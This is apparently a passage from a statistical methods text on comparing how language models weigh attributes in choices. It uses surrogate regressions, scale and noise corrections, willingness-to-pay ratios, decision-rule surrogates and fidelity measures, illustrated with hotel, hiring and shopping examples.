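The simplest way to compare models is to fit the same equation to each one separately and look at the estimates side by side, as Allouah and colleagues did with their three shopping models. Takemoto (2023) also did this in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, giving language models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and calculating nine AMCEs for each model. A positive value meant, for example, sparing people over pets or the young over the old. He then treated the nine values as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between each model and human respondents. This distance gives a quick ranking, but two models can be equally far from the human answers for quite different reasons.

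Separate regressions let every weight differ, but subtracting one weight from another doesn't show how uncertain the difference is. A pooled regression estimates the difference directly. The researcher stacks both models' decisions in one dataset and adds a variable M, which is 0 for one model and 1 for the other:

log-odds = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + M × (δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂)

The w's are the first model's weights, and each δ is the second model's weight minus the first's. If model A is the first and model C is the second, the w's are 2 and 1, and the δ's are −1 and +1. If position matters, the equation also needs a constant and a separate M term, since one model may favour the first option more than the other does.

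When every term has its own interaction with M, the pooled regression gives exactly the same weights as two separate ones, but it also gives a standard error for each δ and allows a single test of all the δ's together. Clustering the standard errors by case accounts for both models having answered the same questions. The researcher can leave out some interactions, which forces the two models' weights on those terms to be equal. This makes the other estimates more precise if the weights really are equal, and biases them if not.

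Leaving out all the interactions produces a blend that may describe neither model. With models A and C and a balanced set of cases, the blend gives quality and low price equal weight. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of choosing the product that is one step better and one step more expensive, but the true figures for the two models are 73% and 27%. Roy and colleagues combined the results for 210 résumés and four models into one regression with 840 résumé-model pairs. Such a regression can show how the models differ only if it allows the weights to vary by model.

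When the models give scores, the researcher can compare them with a single regression. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on every case and regresses the difference on the attributes. Each coefficient equals the difference between the two models' coefficients from separate regressions, and anything about a case that raises both scores equally cancels out.

### A surrogate of the disagreement

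One can also skip the two models' weights and describe the cases on which they disagree. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, developed a method for this called DeltaXplainer. It takes two models that answer yes or no and works in four steps:

1. Combine the data used to train the two models into one set of cases. With language models, whose training data are rarely available, a shared set of experimental cases would have to serve instead.
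2. Run both models on every case, and label the case 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they match.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label. A decision tree splits the cases again and again on one attribute at a time, such as salary above or below some amount, until it reaches final groups called leaves. The only setting is the smallest number of cases a leaf may contain.
4. Keep the leaves that predict disagreement and write the path to each one as a rule, merging repeated tests of the same attribute into a single range.

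In one demonstration, Rida and colleagues compared two loan-approval models, the second retrained after they artificially raised some applicants' age, salary and education. DeltaXplainer produced four rules. One covered applicants with a salary above about 170,825, an education level between 7.17 and 9.17 and an age of at most 109.62. (Ages this high come from the artificial increase.) That rule applied to 158 of the 10,000 cases, and the four rules together applied to 640. Someone about to replace one model with another can act on these rules more easily than on a table of weights, because the rules show which applicants to check.

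Rida and colleagues tested the method on random forests, not language models. They changed the data in three ways before retraining. The results below are for electricity-price data, with each leaf holding at least 1% of the cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases on which the models disagree, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules flag.

| Change before retraining | Average number of rules | Precision | Recall |
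|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed increase in some attributes | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Small random noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled values | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

DeltaXplainer works well when the disagreements are concentrated in one region and poorly when they are scattered. With random noise, the rules missed three-quarters of the disagreements. The tree's overall accuracy was still 95%, because disagreements were so rare that a tree could score well by nearly always predicting agreement. Allowing smaller leaves raised recall only to 0.39 and took over 60 rules. Two language models from competing companies might well differ in this scattered way, and DeltaXplainer would then miss most of the disagreements or produce a list of rules too long to read.

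The rules also don't show the direction of the disagreement. For example, a rule for applicants with high salaries leaves out which model approved them, although a researcher can look that up afterwards. Because each split uses only one attribute, the tree also describes trade-offs poorly. If quality and cheapness vary continuously, models A and C favour different products when the advantage in one attribute is between half and twice the disadvantage in the other. A pooled regression captures this with two δ's, but a tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with many small rules arranged in steps.

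Labels based on each model's more likely choice also hide differences in degree. Models A and B always favour the same product, so their labels never disagree, even though A picks the better product 73% of the time and B 62%. With labels from single sampled choices, noise alone creates disagreement. On the pair in the toy example, two runs of model A disagree 39% of the time, models A and B 44%, and models A and C 61%. A leaf takes the majority label of its cases, so the tree would mark this pair as a disagreement for A and C but not for A and B.

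A different regression on the same disagreements keeps both direction and degree. The researcher takes only the cases where the models chose differently and uses a logistic regression to predict which model chose the first option. If the two models' random variation is independent, the odds that A chose the first option and C the second, as opposed to the reverse, are A's odds divided by C's:

e^(w_A·d) / e^(w_C·d) = e^((w_A − w_C)·d)

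Here w·d is the weighted sum of the differences. The coefficients are therefore A's weights minus C's, or +1 for quality and −1 for cheapness. When A and C disagree on the toy pair, A picks the better product in 88% of cases. For A and B the figure is 62%, so this regression detects the difference that the tree misses. But it discards every case on which the models agree, so it needs more data than the pooled regression to reach the same precision.

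### Local surrogates and LAMP

All of these regressions require the researcher to decide in advance which attributes to vary. That is hard for free text such as a film review. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gets the regression inputs from the language model itself and fits a separate local surrogate to each text.

They first ask the model how likely it is that, say, a review is positive, which factors led to that answer and how important each factor was. They ask ten times, collect 50 factors and have the model condense them into five. They then change the five importance ratings slightly at random, give the model the same review with the altered ratings, and ask for a new probability. After 50 such changes they fit a linear regression:

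p = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₅s₅ + e

Here p is the probability the model reports and each s is the stated importance of a factor. Chen and colleagues compare this to asking 50 clones of a house buyer, each with slightly different priorities, how likely each is to make an offer on the same house.

The review stays the same throughout the fitting, and only the importance that the prompt attaches to each factor changes. Unlike a weight in the earlier regressions, the coefficient β therefore measures how far the reported probability moves when the prompt attaches more importance to a factor such as the acting. A large β could mean that the acting influenced the original answer, or just that the model adjusts its probabilities to fit what it is told. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the coefficients as an account of the underlying mechanism.

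The size of the random changes involves a compromise. If they are too large, a straight line fits badly because the true relationship curves. If they are too small, noise hides their effect. Chen and colleagues approximate the expected squared error for changes of up to δ as

error(δ) = ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

where H measures the curvature, σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of queries and d is the number of factors. (This δ is a radius and has nothing to do with the δ's in the pooled regression.) The error is smallest at

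δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d))

They estimate the curvature from the data and discard any changes larger than δ*, which raised the average R² by between 0.01 and 0.16.

They tested four models on three tasks: whether a film review is positive, whether a prompt is harmless or controversial, and whether a comment is hateful. The average R² values were:

| Model | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hateful comments |
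|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The regressions leave more than half of the variation unexplained in every case, and often more than three-quarters. Chen and colleagues attribute this mostly to texts on which the model is almost certain, where changing the ratings barely moves the probability. The fit is better when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, but R² ranges only from 0.22 to 0.59 there. They also tested for departures from a straight line and found none in 466 of 529 surrogates. With about 50 noisy observations per surrogate, though, such a test can easily miss moderate curvature.

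They also tested the surrogates on new text. A language model rewrote each original to change the emphasis on its factors, and the surrogate predicted the probability that the model under study would assign to the new version. For GPT-4.1 mini on film reviews, the mean squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.173 for always predicting 0.5. Across all models and tasks, the surrogates' errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.076. These errors are small, but they were not compared with an obvious baseline, the model's own probability for the original text. The rewritten versions stay close to the originals, so that probability might have predicted the new answers just as well.

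In a further test, three specialists judged which way each factor should affect the diagnosis in 13 gastroenterology cases. Their agreement with the surrogates' coefficients ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.64 among the specialists. This suggests that some of the coefficients are medically sensible.

LAMP is of limited use for comparing how two models weigh the same factors, because each model names its own. One model's coefficient for "sarcastic tone" has no counterpart if the other model lists "weak plot" instead. A researcher could give both models the same list of factors, the same starting ratings and the same random changes. The coefficients would then be comparable, but they would still measure how each model responds to a factor's stated importance, not to changes in the text.

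## Putting two models' weights on a common scale

The weights in a logistic surrogate depend on how noisy a model's choices are as well as on how it trades one attribute against another. Suppose a language model picks the first of two options whenever

w·d + s·ε > 0

Here w·d is the weighted sum of the differences between the options, ε is random noise from the standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve centred on zero) and s is the size of the noise. Dividing both sides by s gives the equivalent condition ε > −(w/s)·d, and for the logistic distribution the probability of this is

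P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w/s)·d)

This is the formula that logistic regression fits, with w/s in place of the weights. The regression therefore recovers w/s, and no amount of data can separate w from s. The factor 1/s, which multiplies every weight, is the scale.

Toy model A has weights of 2 on quality and 1 on cheapness, and toy model B has weights of 1 and 0.5. Both could have the same underlying weights, 2 and 1, with twice as much noise in model B. Noise alone can't explain the difference between model A and model C, whose weights are 1 and 2, because multiplying 2 and 1 by the same number can't give 1 and 2.

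Least squares on scores doesn't have this problem. More noise makes the estimated weights less precise but doesn't shrink them, because the researcher observes the score itself and can estimate the size of the noise separately.

Choice noise includes anything that affects the decision but is missing from the surrogate, such as an attribute the researcher left out or an interaction between two attributes. A language model can therefore have choice noise even if it always gives the same answer to the same case.

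### When different noise looks like different weights

Allison (*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, 1999) warned sociologists about this problem using data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. Separate logistic regressions for men and women predicted who was promoted to associate professor. The weight on the number of published articles was 0.0737 for men and 0.0340 for women, so each extra article raised the odds of promotion by about 7.6% for men and 3.5% for women. The difference was statistically significant, so it looked as if universities gave women less credit for their work.

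But every weight was smaller for women, not just the one on articles. Women's careers were more varied at the time, so factors missing from the regression may have mattered more for them. Such factors add noise, which would shrink all the women's weights even if universities judged both sexes the same way. According to Allison's formula, leaving out a factor that is unrelated to the other attributes divides their weights by roughly √(1 + σ²), where σ is the size of that factor's influence relative to the remaining noise. If the two are equal, the weights fall by about 30%.

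As a remedy, Allison fit one regression to both sexes, keeping the underlying weights the same but letting the amount of noise differ. The estimated noise was 26% smaller for men. Separate regressions did not fit significantly better than this one (p = 0.13), so unequal noise was enough to explain the data. When Allison also let the weight on articles differ, the difference in that weight was no longer significant.

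Fairly small differences in noise can mislead. Hoetker (2004), in *Confounded Coefficients*, simulated two groups with identical underlying weights, 1,000 times at each of several noise levels, and applied the usual test for a difference in one weight:

| Noise in the second group, relative to the first | False differences in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Equal | 55 |
| 20% more | 223 |
| 40% more | 681 |
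| 60% more | 923 |
| Twice as much | 997 |

Noise can also hide real differences. In another simulation, one attribute had a 25% larger effect in the group with three times the noise. The regression found a significant difference in the correct direction in only 4 of 1,000 runs, and in the wrong direction in 94.

Allison's remedy can lead to the opposite mistake, mistaking different weights for different noise. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, simulated groups with equal noise and different weights. Allison's test for unequal noise gave a false positive in the vast majority of runs. The test assumes that the weights are equal, so the regression can only fit a difference in weights by adjusting the noise.

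Williams also found that the conclusion about the biochemists depends on the order of the tests. Allison allowed for unequal noise first and then found no significant difference in the weight on articles. If we instead let the weight on articles differ first, that difference is significant and the difference in noise is not. Both explanations fit the data about equally well.

### Whether the noise matters for the question

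Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that most researchers can ignore the problem because they want to know about the observed outcome. If a treatment multiplies the odds of success by six in one group and by four in another, that is a fact about how often people succeed, whether or not the second group has more noise. The noise matters only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about an unobserved quantity behind the outcome. Kuha and Mills think such cases are rare in the social sciences, but they give the economics of choice as one example, where the unobserved quantity is the difference in utility between two products.

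A seller who wants to know how many more sales a better product would bring needs the observed probabilities. Model B responds less to quality than model A, so the seller gains fewer sales from it, whatever the reason. But someone choosing a shopping agent for a customer on a tight budget may want to know how each model trades quality against price. Models A and B make this trade-off identically, though comparing their raw weights would wrongly suggest that they differ.

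### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Dividing one of a model's weights by another cancels the noise scale s, because (w₁/s) / (w₂/s) = w₁/w₂. If the attribute in the denominator is price, the ratio is the model's willingness to pay, which is the price increase that would exactly offset a one-unit improvement in the other attribute.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this to compare three models acting as travel assistants. The hotel rooms differed in seven attributes taken from a study of guests in Hong Kong by Masiero and colleagues (2015): view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. Reusens and colleagues paired the 480 possible rooms at random into 240 choices, put them to each model at temperature zero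 and fitted a logit to the answers.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Weight on price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Willingness to pay for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Pseudo R² | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The raw weight on club access is five times as large for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. But willingness to pay for club access is less than half as large for Gemini as for Llama, and the order of all three models reverses.

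The calculation needs one extra step because Reusens and colleagues standardised the attributes, so each weight is the effect of one standard deviation. To get back to Hong Kong dollars, they multiply the ratio of weights by the standard deviation of price and divide by that of club access:

willingness to pay = (weight on club access / −weight on price) × (SD of price / SD of club access)

The standard deviation of the five prices is HK$565.7. Club access is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and 565.7 / 0.5 ≈ 1,131. The figures are then

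- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 9.94 / 13.25 × 1,131 ≈ HK$849
- Llama 3.3 70B: 1.94 / 1.17 × 1,131 ≈ HK$1,875 (the published figure, from unrounded weights, is HK$1,874)

Position effects need the same conversion. Both models favoured the first room, and the regression constants that measure this preference are similar, at 1.98 for Llama and 2.42 for Gemini. Dividing each constant by that model's weight on one dollar shows that being listed first was worth as much as a discount of about HK$957 with Llama but only HK$103 with Gemini.

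The order of the rooms does not explain the reversal, which remained when Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every pair. Willingness to pay for club access was then HK$1,529 for Llama and HK$725 for Gemini. Llama's figures should still not be taken too literally, because HK$1,874 is more than the largest price gap in the experiment, HK$1,600, and so relies on extending a straight line beyond the data.

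Willingness to pay also depends on the wording. The prompt explained that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without that explanation, Llama's figure fell to HK$864, and the averages for all three models fell by almost half. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view almost doubled Gemini's willingness to pay for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' figures. Ratios remove the effect of noise but not these changes, which are in the trade-offs themselves, so a comparison of willingness to pay applies only to the description of the room used in the prompt.

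### How the denominator affects the comparison

A high willingness to pay can mean that a model gives an amenity a lot of weight or that it gives price very little. Comparing club access with another attribute helps distinguish the two. Relative to free cancellation, Gemini gives club access more weight (9.94 / 5.14 ≈ 1.9) than Llama does (1.94 / 1.68 ≈ 1.2). This is consistent with the price comparison because Llama gives both amenities more weight relative to price than Gemini does, and the difference is larger for free cancellation. A claim that one model "cares more" about an attribute is therefore incomplete without the attribute used for comparison.

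Ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If an amenity has a weight of 2 and price has a weight of −0.10, the ratio is −20. With a price weight of −0.02 it is −100, and with +0.02 it is 100. A standard error of 0.1 on the price weight would make these three cases impossible to distinguish.

This happened when Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. Price had probably almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, so the exact figure means very little.

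Reusens and colleagues then added three past bookings in which the user had chosen the more expensive room. Gemini's weight on price became positive, which made its willingness to pay negative for every amenity. Taken literally, this means Gemini would accept a better room only at a discount. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of the method and don't report the figures. They also left out four smaller models, partly because some had positive price weights and partly because these models often chose the first room regardless of what it offered.

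When the price weight is near zero, a researcher can report it directly and use another attribute as the denominator, preferably one that clearly affects both models' choices. Ratios still need plenty of data because they combine the errors of two estimates. Hoetker simulated two groups in which the true ratios were 2.0 and 2.4. A test of the ratios detected the difference in 614 of 1,000 runs when each run had 1,000 observations, and in 411 when each had 100.

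### Normalised weights and probability effects

Normalising avoids picking one attribute as the denominator. The usual method is to divide each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Models A and B then both have shares of 67% for quality and 33% for cheapness, and model C has the reverse. The sum is close to zero only if none of the attributes affects the choices, so the shares don't become huge when the price weight is near zero, as willingness to pay does.

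Applied to the standardised weights in the hotel study, this gives the following shares for the four attributes on which the models differ most clearly or which matter most:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 27% | 33% | 27% |
| Price | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| Free cancellation | 24% | 17% | 14% |
| Guest smartphone | 19% | 9% | 4% |

Club access has the same share of the total weight for Llama and Gemini. The main differences are that price has a much larger share for Gemini, and cancellation and the phone have larger shares for Llama. These shares are easier to read than six separate ratios, and they show that Llama's high willingness to pay for the club comes largely from its low weight on price.

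Shares have a weakness too, because they depend on the design of the cases. If the hotel prices had varied half as much and nothing else had changed, the standardised weight on price would be half as large for both models. The share of club access would then be about 30% for Llama and 33% for Gemini, although neither model would have changed how it chooses. Adding or removing an attribute also changes the shares of all the others.

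Effects on probability, such as the AMCE, avoid ratios but still shrink as noise increases, as they did for toy model B. They suit the seller who wants to predict sales but would mislead someone who wants to know about trade-offs.

The AMCE can also miss a difference in trade-offs when there is very little noise. Suppose a version of model A always picks the option with the higher weighted sum, and the products have either high or low quality and either high or low cheapness. Its AMCEs are 50 points for quality and 25 for cheapness. A model with weights of 10 and 1 would have the same AMCEs, because it ranks the four products in the same order. To distinguish the two models, the researcher needs more levels of quality and cheapness, so that some products are much cheaper and only slightly worse.

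### The two-step test of Swait and Louviere

None of these measures tests whether noise alone could explain the difference between two models. Marketing researchers faced the same question when they compared surveys. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) explains that researchers can't estimate the scale of a single data set, but can estimate the ratio of two data sets' scales if both share the same underlying weights. It recommends ruling out a difference in noise alone before concluding that the weights differ.

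The standard method comes from Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*. For two language models and K weights, it works like this:

1. Fit a separate regression to each model and add up the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the regressions fit. Then fit one pooled regression in which both models have the same weights, except that a free factor λ multiplies all of the second model's weights. If the separate regressions fit significantly better, the models' trade-offs differ, and the test ends there.
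2. If they don't, compare the pooled regression with another in which λ is fixed at 1. If the free λ improves the fit significantly, the models have the same trade-offs but different amounts of noise.

The statistic for the first step, as a health survey, *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, writes it, is

LR = −2(LL_R − LL_U)

where LL_R is the log-likelihood of the pooled regression and LL_U is the total for the separate ones. The separate regressions have 2K weights between them, while the pooled one has K weights and λ. The difference is K − 1, so if only the noise differs, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The second step has one degree of freedom, for λ. Allison's comparison of the pooled and separate regressions is the same as the first step. It had five weights and four degrees of freedom, with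 a free constant for each sex.

Ordinary software can fit the pooled regression. The researcher multiplies all the attribute differences in the second model's data by a trial value of λ, stacks the two data sets, and fits a normal logistic regression. The researcher repeats this for many values of λ and keeps the one that fits best. With more than two data sets, researchers fix the scale at 1 in one of them and estimate it in the others. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017) did this in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, which compared four ways of presenting travel options such as car and bus and found no significant difference in the weights.

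For toy models A and B, the pooled regression fits as well as the separate ones when λ is 0.5, so the first step should not reject and the second should detect the difference in noise. For A and C, no λ fits well, and the first step will reject with enough data. The hotel weights look more like the comparison of A and C. Gemini's weight is about 11 times Llama's on price, 5 times on club access, 3 times on cancellation and 1.1 times on the phone. If noise were the only difference, these multiples would all be about the same.

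When the first step rejects equal preferences, the test can't show whether the noise differs too. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe where the first step showed that preferences differed between the countries (χ² = 44.47, p < 0.01). The researchers therefore could not test for a difference in noise and analysed each country separately.

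Testing for differences in the weights before differences in the noise avoids one of Williams's objections to Allison's procedure. But when most of one model's weights are larger by a similar factor, λ can still account for part of a real difference. In Williams's simulations, a test like the one in the first step became less likely to detect true differences as the two sets of weights became closer to proportional. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that two models weigh everything alike, especially with few cases.

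A rejection doesn't show which weights differ either. To find out, the researcher has to assume that at least one attribute has the same underlying weight in both models and measure the others against it. Kuha and Mills point out that different assumptions of this kind can fit the data equally well but give very different estimates. In the hotel study, using price as the fixed attribute would lead to the opposite conclusion about club access from using free cancellation. The chi-squared calculation also treats all decisions as independent, but two language models usually answer the same cases, so a resampling test is safer.

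### Perfect separation

Reusens and colleagues also told the models that the user was a student who wanted to travel the world as cheaply as possible. Gemini then took the cheapest room every time, so the logistic regression had no finite solution. If the rooms in a pair are one price step apart, a weight of 2 on cheapness gives the observed choice a probability of 0.88, a weight of 5 gives 0.993, and a weight of 10 gives 0.99995. A larger weight always fits better. Statisticians call this perfect separation, and in terms of w/s, it occurs when the noise s is zero.

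The choices still put an upper limit on willingness to pay. Because prices came in steps of HK$400, a model that always takes the cheaper room must value the extra amenities of the other room in the closest pairs at less than HK$400. Gaps of HK$20 or HK$50 might have produced some exceptions and a finite estimate. When a model's choices separate perfectly, adding harder cases is better than collecting more of the same.

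Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheapest room in over 95% of the student cases. These choices fell just short of perfect separation, so the regressions had solutions, but the data contained little information about anything except price. Several estimates were negative, including −HK$190 for club access with Llama.

If the researcher can't add new cases, they can penalise large weights, for example by subtracting half the square of each weight from the log-likelihood. With perfect separation, though, the penalty largely determines the result. Suppose a model picks the cheaper room in 100 pairs that are all one price step apart. The estimated weight on cheapness is about 3.4 with that penalty and about 5.2 with one a tenth as strong. Even with the same penalty for every model, the size of a separated model's weights shows little more than that its choices are very consistent. The penalised regression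 is more useful for predicting choices than for measuring how much models differ in their sensitivity to price.

A Bayesian analysis has the same feature, because the prior distribution on the weights acts as a penalty. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) relies on a prior for this reason and repeats the analysis with three other priors to check that the conclusions hold.

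### What temperature does to the weights

Temperature should affect the scale and leave the trade-offs alone, at least when a model answers with a single token. The model assigns each possible answer a number called a logit, and at temperature T the log-odds of answering A rather than B are

(logit of A − logit of B) / T

If the difference in logits is a weighted sum of the attributes, halving the temperature doubles every weight and leaves their ratios unchanged. Reusens and colleagues' hotel results are consistent with this. When they repeated the experiment ten times at a temperature of 0.7, willingness to pay was similar to that at zero, although Llama's estimates varied a lot from run to run.

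Helzner measured the scale directly. In this study, the value of each option is its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the model appears to assign them. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. A conditional logit multiplies these expected utilities by a sensitivity parameter α, which plays the role of 1/s. At α = 0 choices are random, and as α grows, the model more reliably chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

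GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which insurance claims to send for investigation and which gambles to take on urns, some of them with uncertain contents. Each model made 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures. The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-unit increase in temperature, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
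| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

Higher temperatures made GPT-4o less sensitive to expected utility in both tasks. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper for Claude, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Claude was also tested only up to a temperature of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o.

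Temperature accounted for only part of the noise. If it had accounted for all of it, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 would have divided GPT-4o's α by five, but on the urn gambles α fell only from 107 to 52. α was also just 110 at temperature zero, where sampling adds almost no randomness. The rest of the noise presumably comes from whatever the expected-utility equation leaves out. It is hard to be more precise because the models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on those assessments, and a higher temperature could have made either stage noisier.

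Giving two models the same temperature therefore doesn't put them on the same scale. The gaps between logits may be larger in one model than in the other before temperature is applied, and the surrogate may leave out more of what drives one model's choices than the other's. Values of α from different experiments aren't comparable either, since α depends on the range of outcomes that is rescaled to 0 to 1. Helzner compares α only within a task and doesn't use it to rank the two models by how rational they are.

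## When the regression has the wrong form

Two language models score job applicants who may have a degree, relevant experience, or both. Both models give 40 points to an applicant with neither and add 10 for experience. Model D adds 20 for a degree, while model E adds 20 for a degree only if the applicant also has experience.

| Applicant | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Degree only | 60 | 40 |
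| Experience only | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

Suppose a researcher fits a regression that only adds up effects, using equal numbers of each kind of applicant. Model D gets a weight of 20 on the degree and 10 on experience, and model E gets 10 and 20. The two models seem to have opposite priorities, although they give the same score to three of the four kinds of applicant. This is a surrogate artefact, an apparent difference that comes from the regression and not from how the models weigh attributes. R² is 1.00 for model D and 0.83 for model E. The lower value hints that the regression has the wrong form for model E, but many researchers would accept 0.83.

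Model E's weights are correct as averages. A degree is worth 0 points to half of its applicants and 20 to the other half. The researcher goes wrong by reading the average of 10 as something that applies to everyone. Adding a variable for having both a degree and experience fixes this:

| Term | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 20 | 0 |
| Experience | 10 | 10 |
| Both together | 0 | 20 |

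The weights on experience now match, and the only disagreement left is whether a degree counts without experience.

### Interactions, thresholds and one-attribute rules

Ten attributes have 45 possible pairwise interactions, so researchers often leave most of them out. Herbinger and colleagues study model-based trees, which search for interactions automatically. A model-based tree fits a linear regression to all the cases, finds the split that most improves the fit when each side gets its own regression, and repeats this within each side. For model E, it would split on experience and find a weight of 20 on the degree in one group and 0 in the other. Small changes in the data can move the splits. Two language models could also end up with different splits, and their weights would then describe different groups of cases, so a comparison needs to use the same splits for both.

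A straight line can mislead in a similar way when one model has a threshold. Suppose model F adds 1.5 points per year of experience, while model G adds 10 points to anyone with at least six years and nothing to anyone else. The estimated weight per year then depends on which applicants the researcher invents:

| Years of experience in the cases | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
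| 4 to 7 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first study would find no difference between the models, the second would find model G far more sensitive to experience, and the third would find that it ignores experience. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) state in *Models as Approximations I* that, in general, an analyst can't treat the mix of cases as a fixed background to the regression if the true relationship is not linear. Giving each level of the attribute its own variable, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for daily rates, would reveal the step.

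Some models may not trade attributes off at all. For example, a shopping agent might choose the better-rated product if the ratings differ by at least half a star, and the cheaper one otherwise. If the better-rated product in an experiment always costs €20 more and leads by either 0.1 or 1 star, a weighted sum that values a star at between €20 and €200 predicts every choice correctly. But it also predicts that the agent would give up a full star to save €500, which this agent would never do. Another agent that does value a star at €100 would make the same choices in the experiment, so the regression can't distinguish the two agents unless the experiment includes larger price gaps.

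### Missing and correlated attributes

When the regression leaves out an attribute that is correlated with one it includes, the included attribute takes over part of its effect:

estimated weight = true weight + (weight on the missing attribute) × (change in the missing attribute per unit of the included one)

Suppose each year of experience makes a CV 0.2 pages longer, and two models both add 1 point to a CV's score per year of experience. If one model also adds 5 points per page, a regression that omits length estimates that model's weight on experience as 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, twice the other model's. Random assignment prevents this for the attributes the researcher varies, but written descriptions can also differ in unplanned ways, such as length or tone.

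Including both attributes removes the bias but makes it hard to say which one matters. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities. They asked about 200 pairs in each category, in both orders and with 50 wordings. The five models they tested on numbers picked the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. These models also tended to pick the number with the higher digit sum, but larger numbers usually have higher digit sums, so this could be the same preference measured twice.

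To separate such effects, Blumer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with all the attributes, then tested it on new pairs that differed in one attribute and were as similar as possible in the others. The regression's predictions correlated with the win rates in these pairs at .94 for numbers and .88 for names. Some effects looked very different from the raw win rates. Multiples of 10 had won only 37% to 52% of their original comparisons, but in the new pairs, being a multiple of 10 increased the win rate by 31% to 35% from a baseline of 0.5.

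No two numbers can differ only in whether they are multiples of 10, because a number is a multiple of 10 exactly when it is both even and a multiple of 5. This variable is therefore the product of two others, and its weight is an interaction. It measures what a number gains from having both properties, beyond the separate effect of each. With most of the models, even numbers and multiples of 5 lost slightly more often than they won, which may be why the gain did not show up in the raw win rates.

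When two models' weights differ on correlated attributes, comparing the sums of the weights is safer than comparing the weights separately. If two standardised attributes have a correlation of 0.9, each weight is estimated much less precisely than if the attributes were uncorrelated, but the variance of the sum is roughly halved. It can therefore take much less data to show that two models respond equally strongly to large numbers with large digits than to show which of the two properties each model responds to.

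### Measuring fidelity

A surrogate's accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which it predicts the language model's choice. Accuracy is easy to understand but needs a baseline. If the language model picks the first option 80% of the time, a surrogate that always predicts the first option is 80% accurate without using any attributes. Accuracy also doesn't reflect confidence, so a predicted probability of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

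Pseudo R² takes confidence into account. The most common version is

pseudo R² = 1 − LL / LL₀

where LL is the log-likelihood of the surrogate and LL₀ is that of a baseline without attributes. Suppose a surrogate gives a probability of 0.8 to every choice the model actually makes. With two options and a baseline that guesses at random, its pseudo R² is 0.68. With eight options it is 0.89, because the baseline does worse. Researchers therefore can't compare pseudo R² between studies with different numbers of options. They also can't read it as the share of variance explained, as they can with the ordinary R² for scores.

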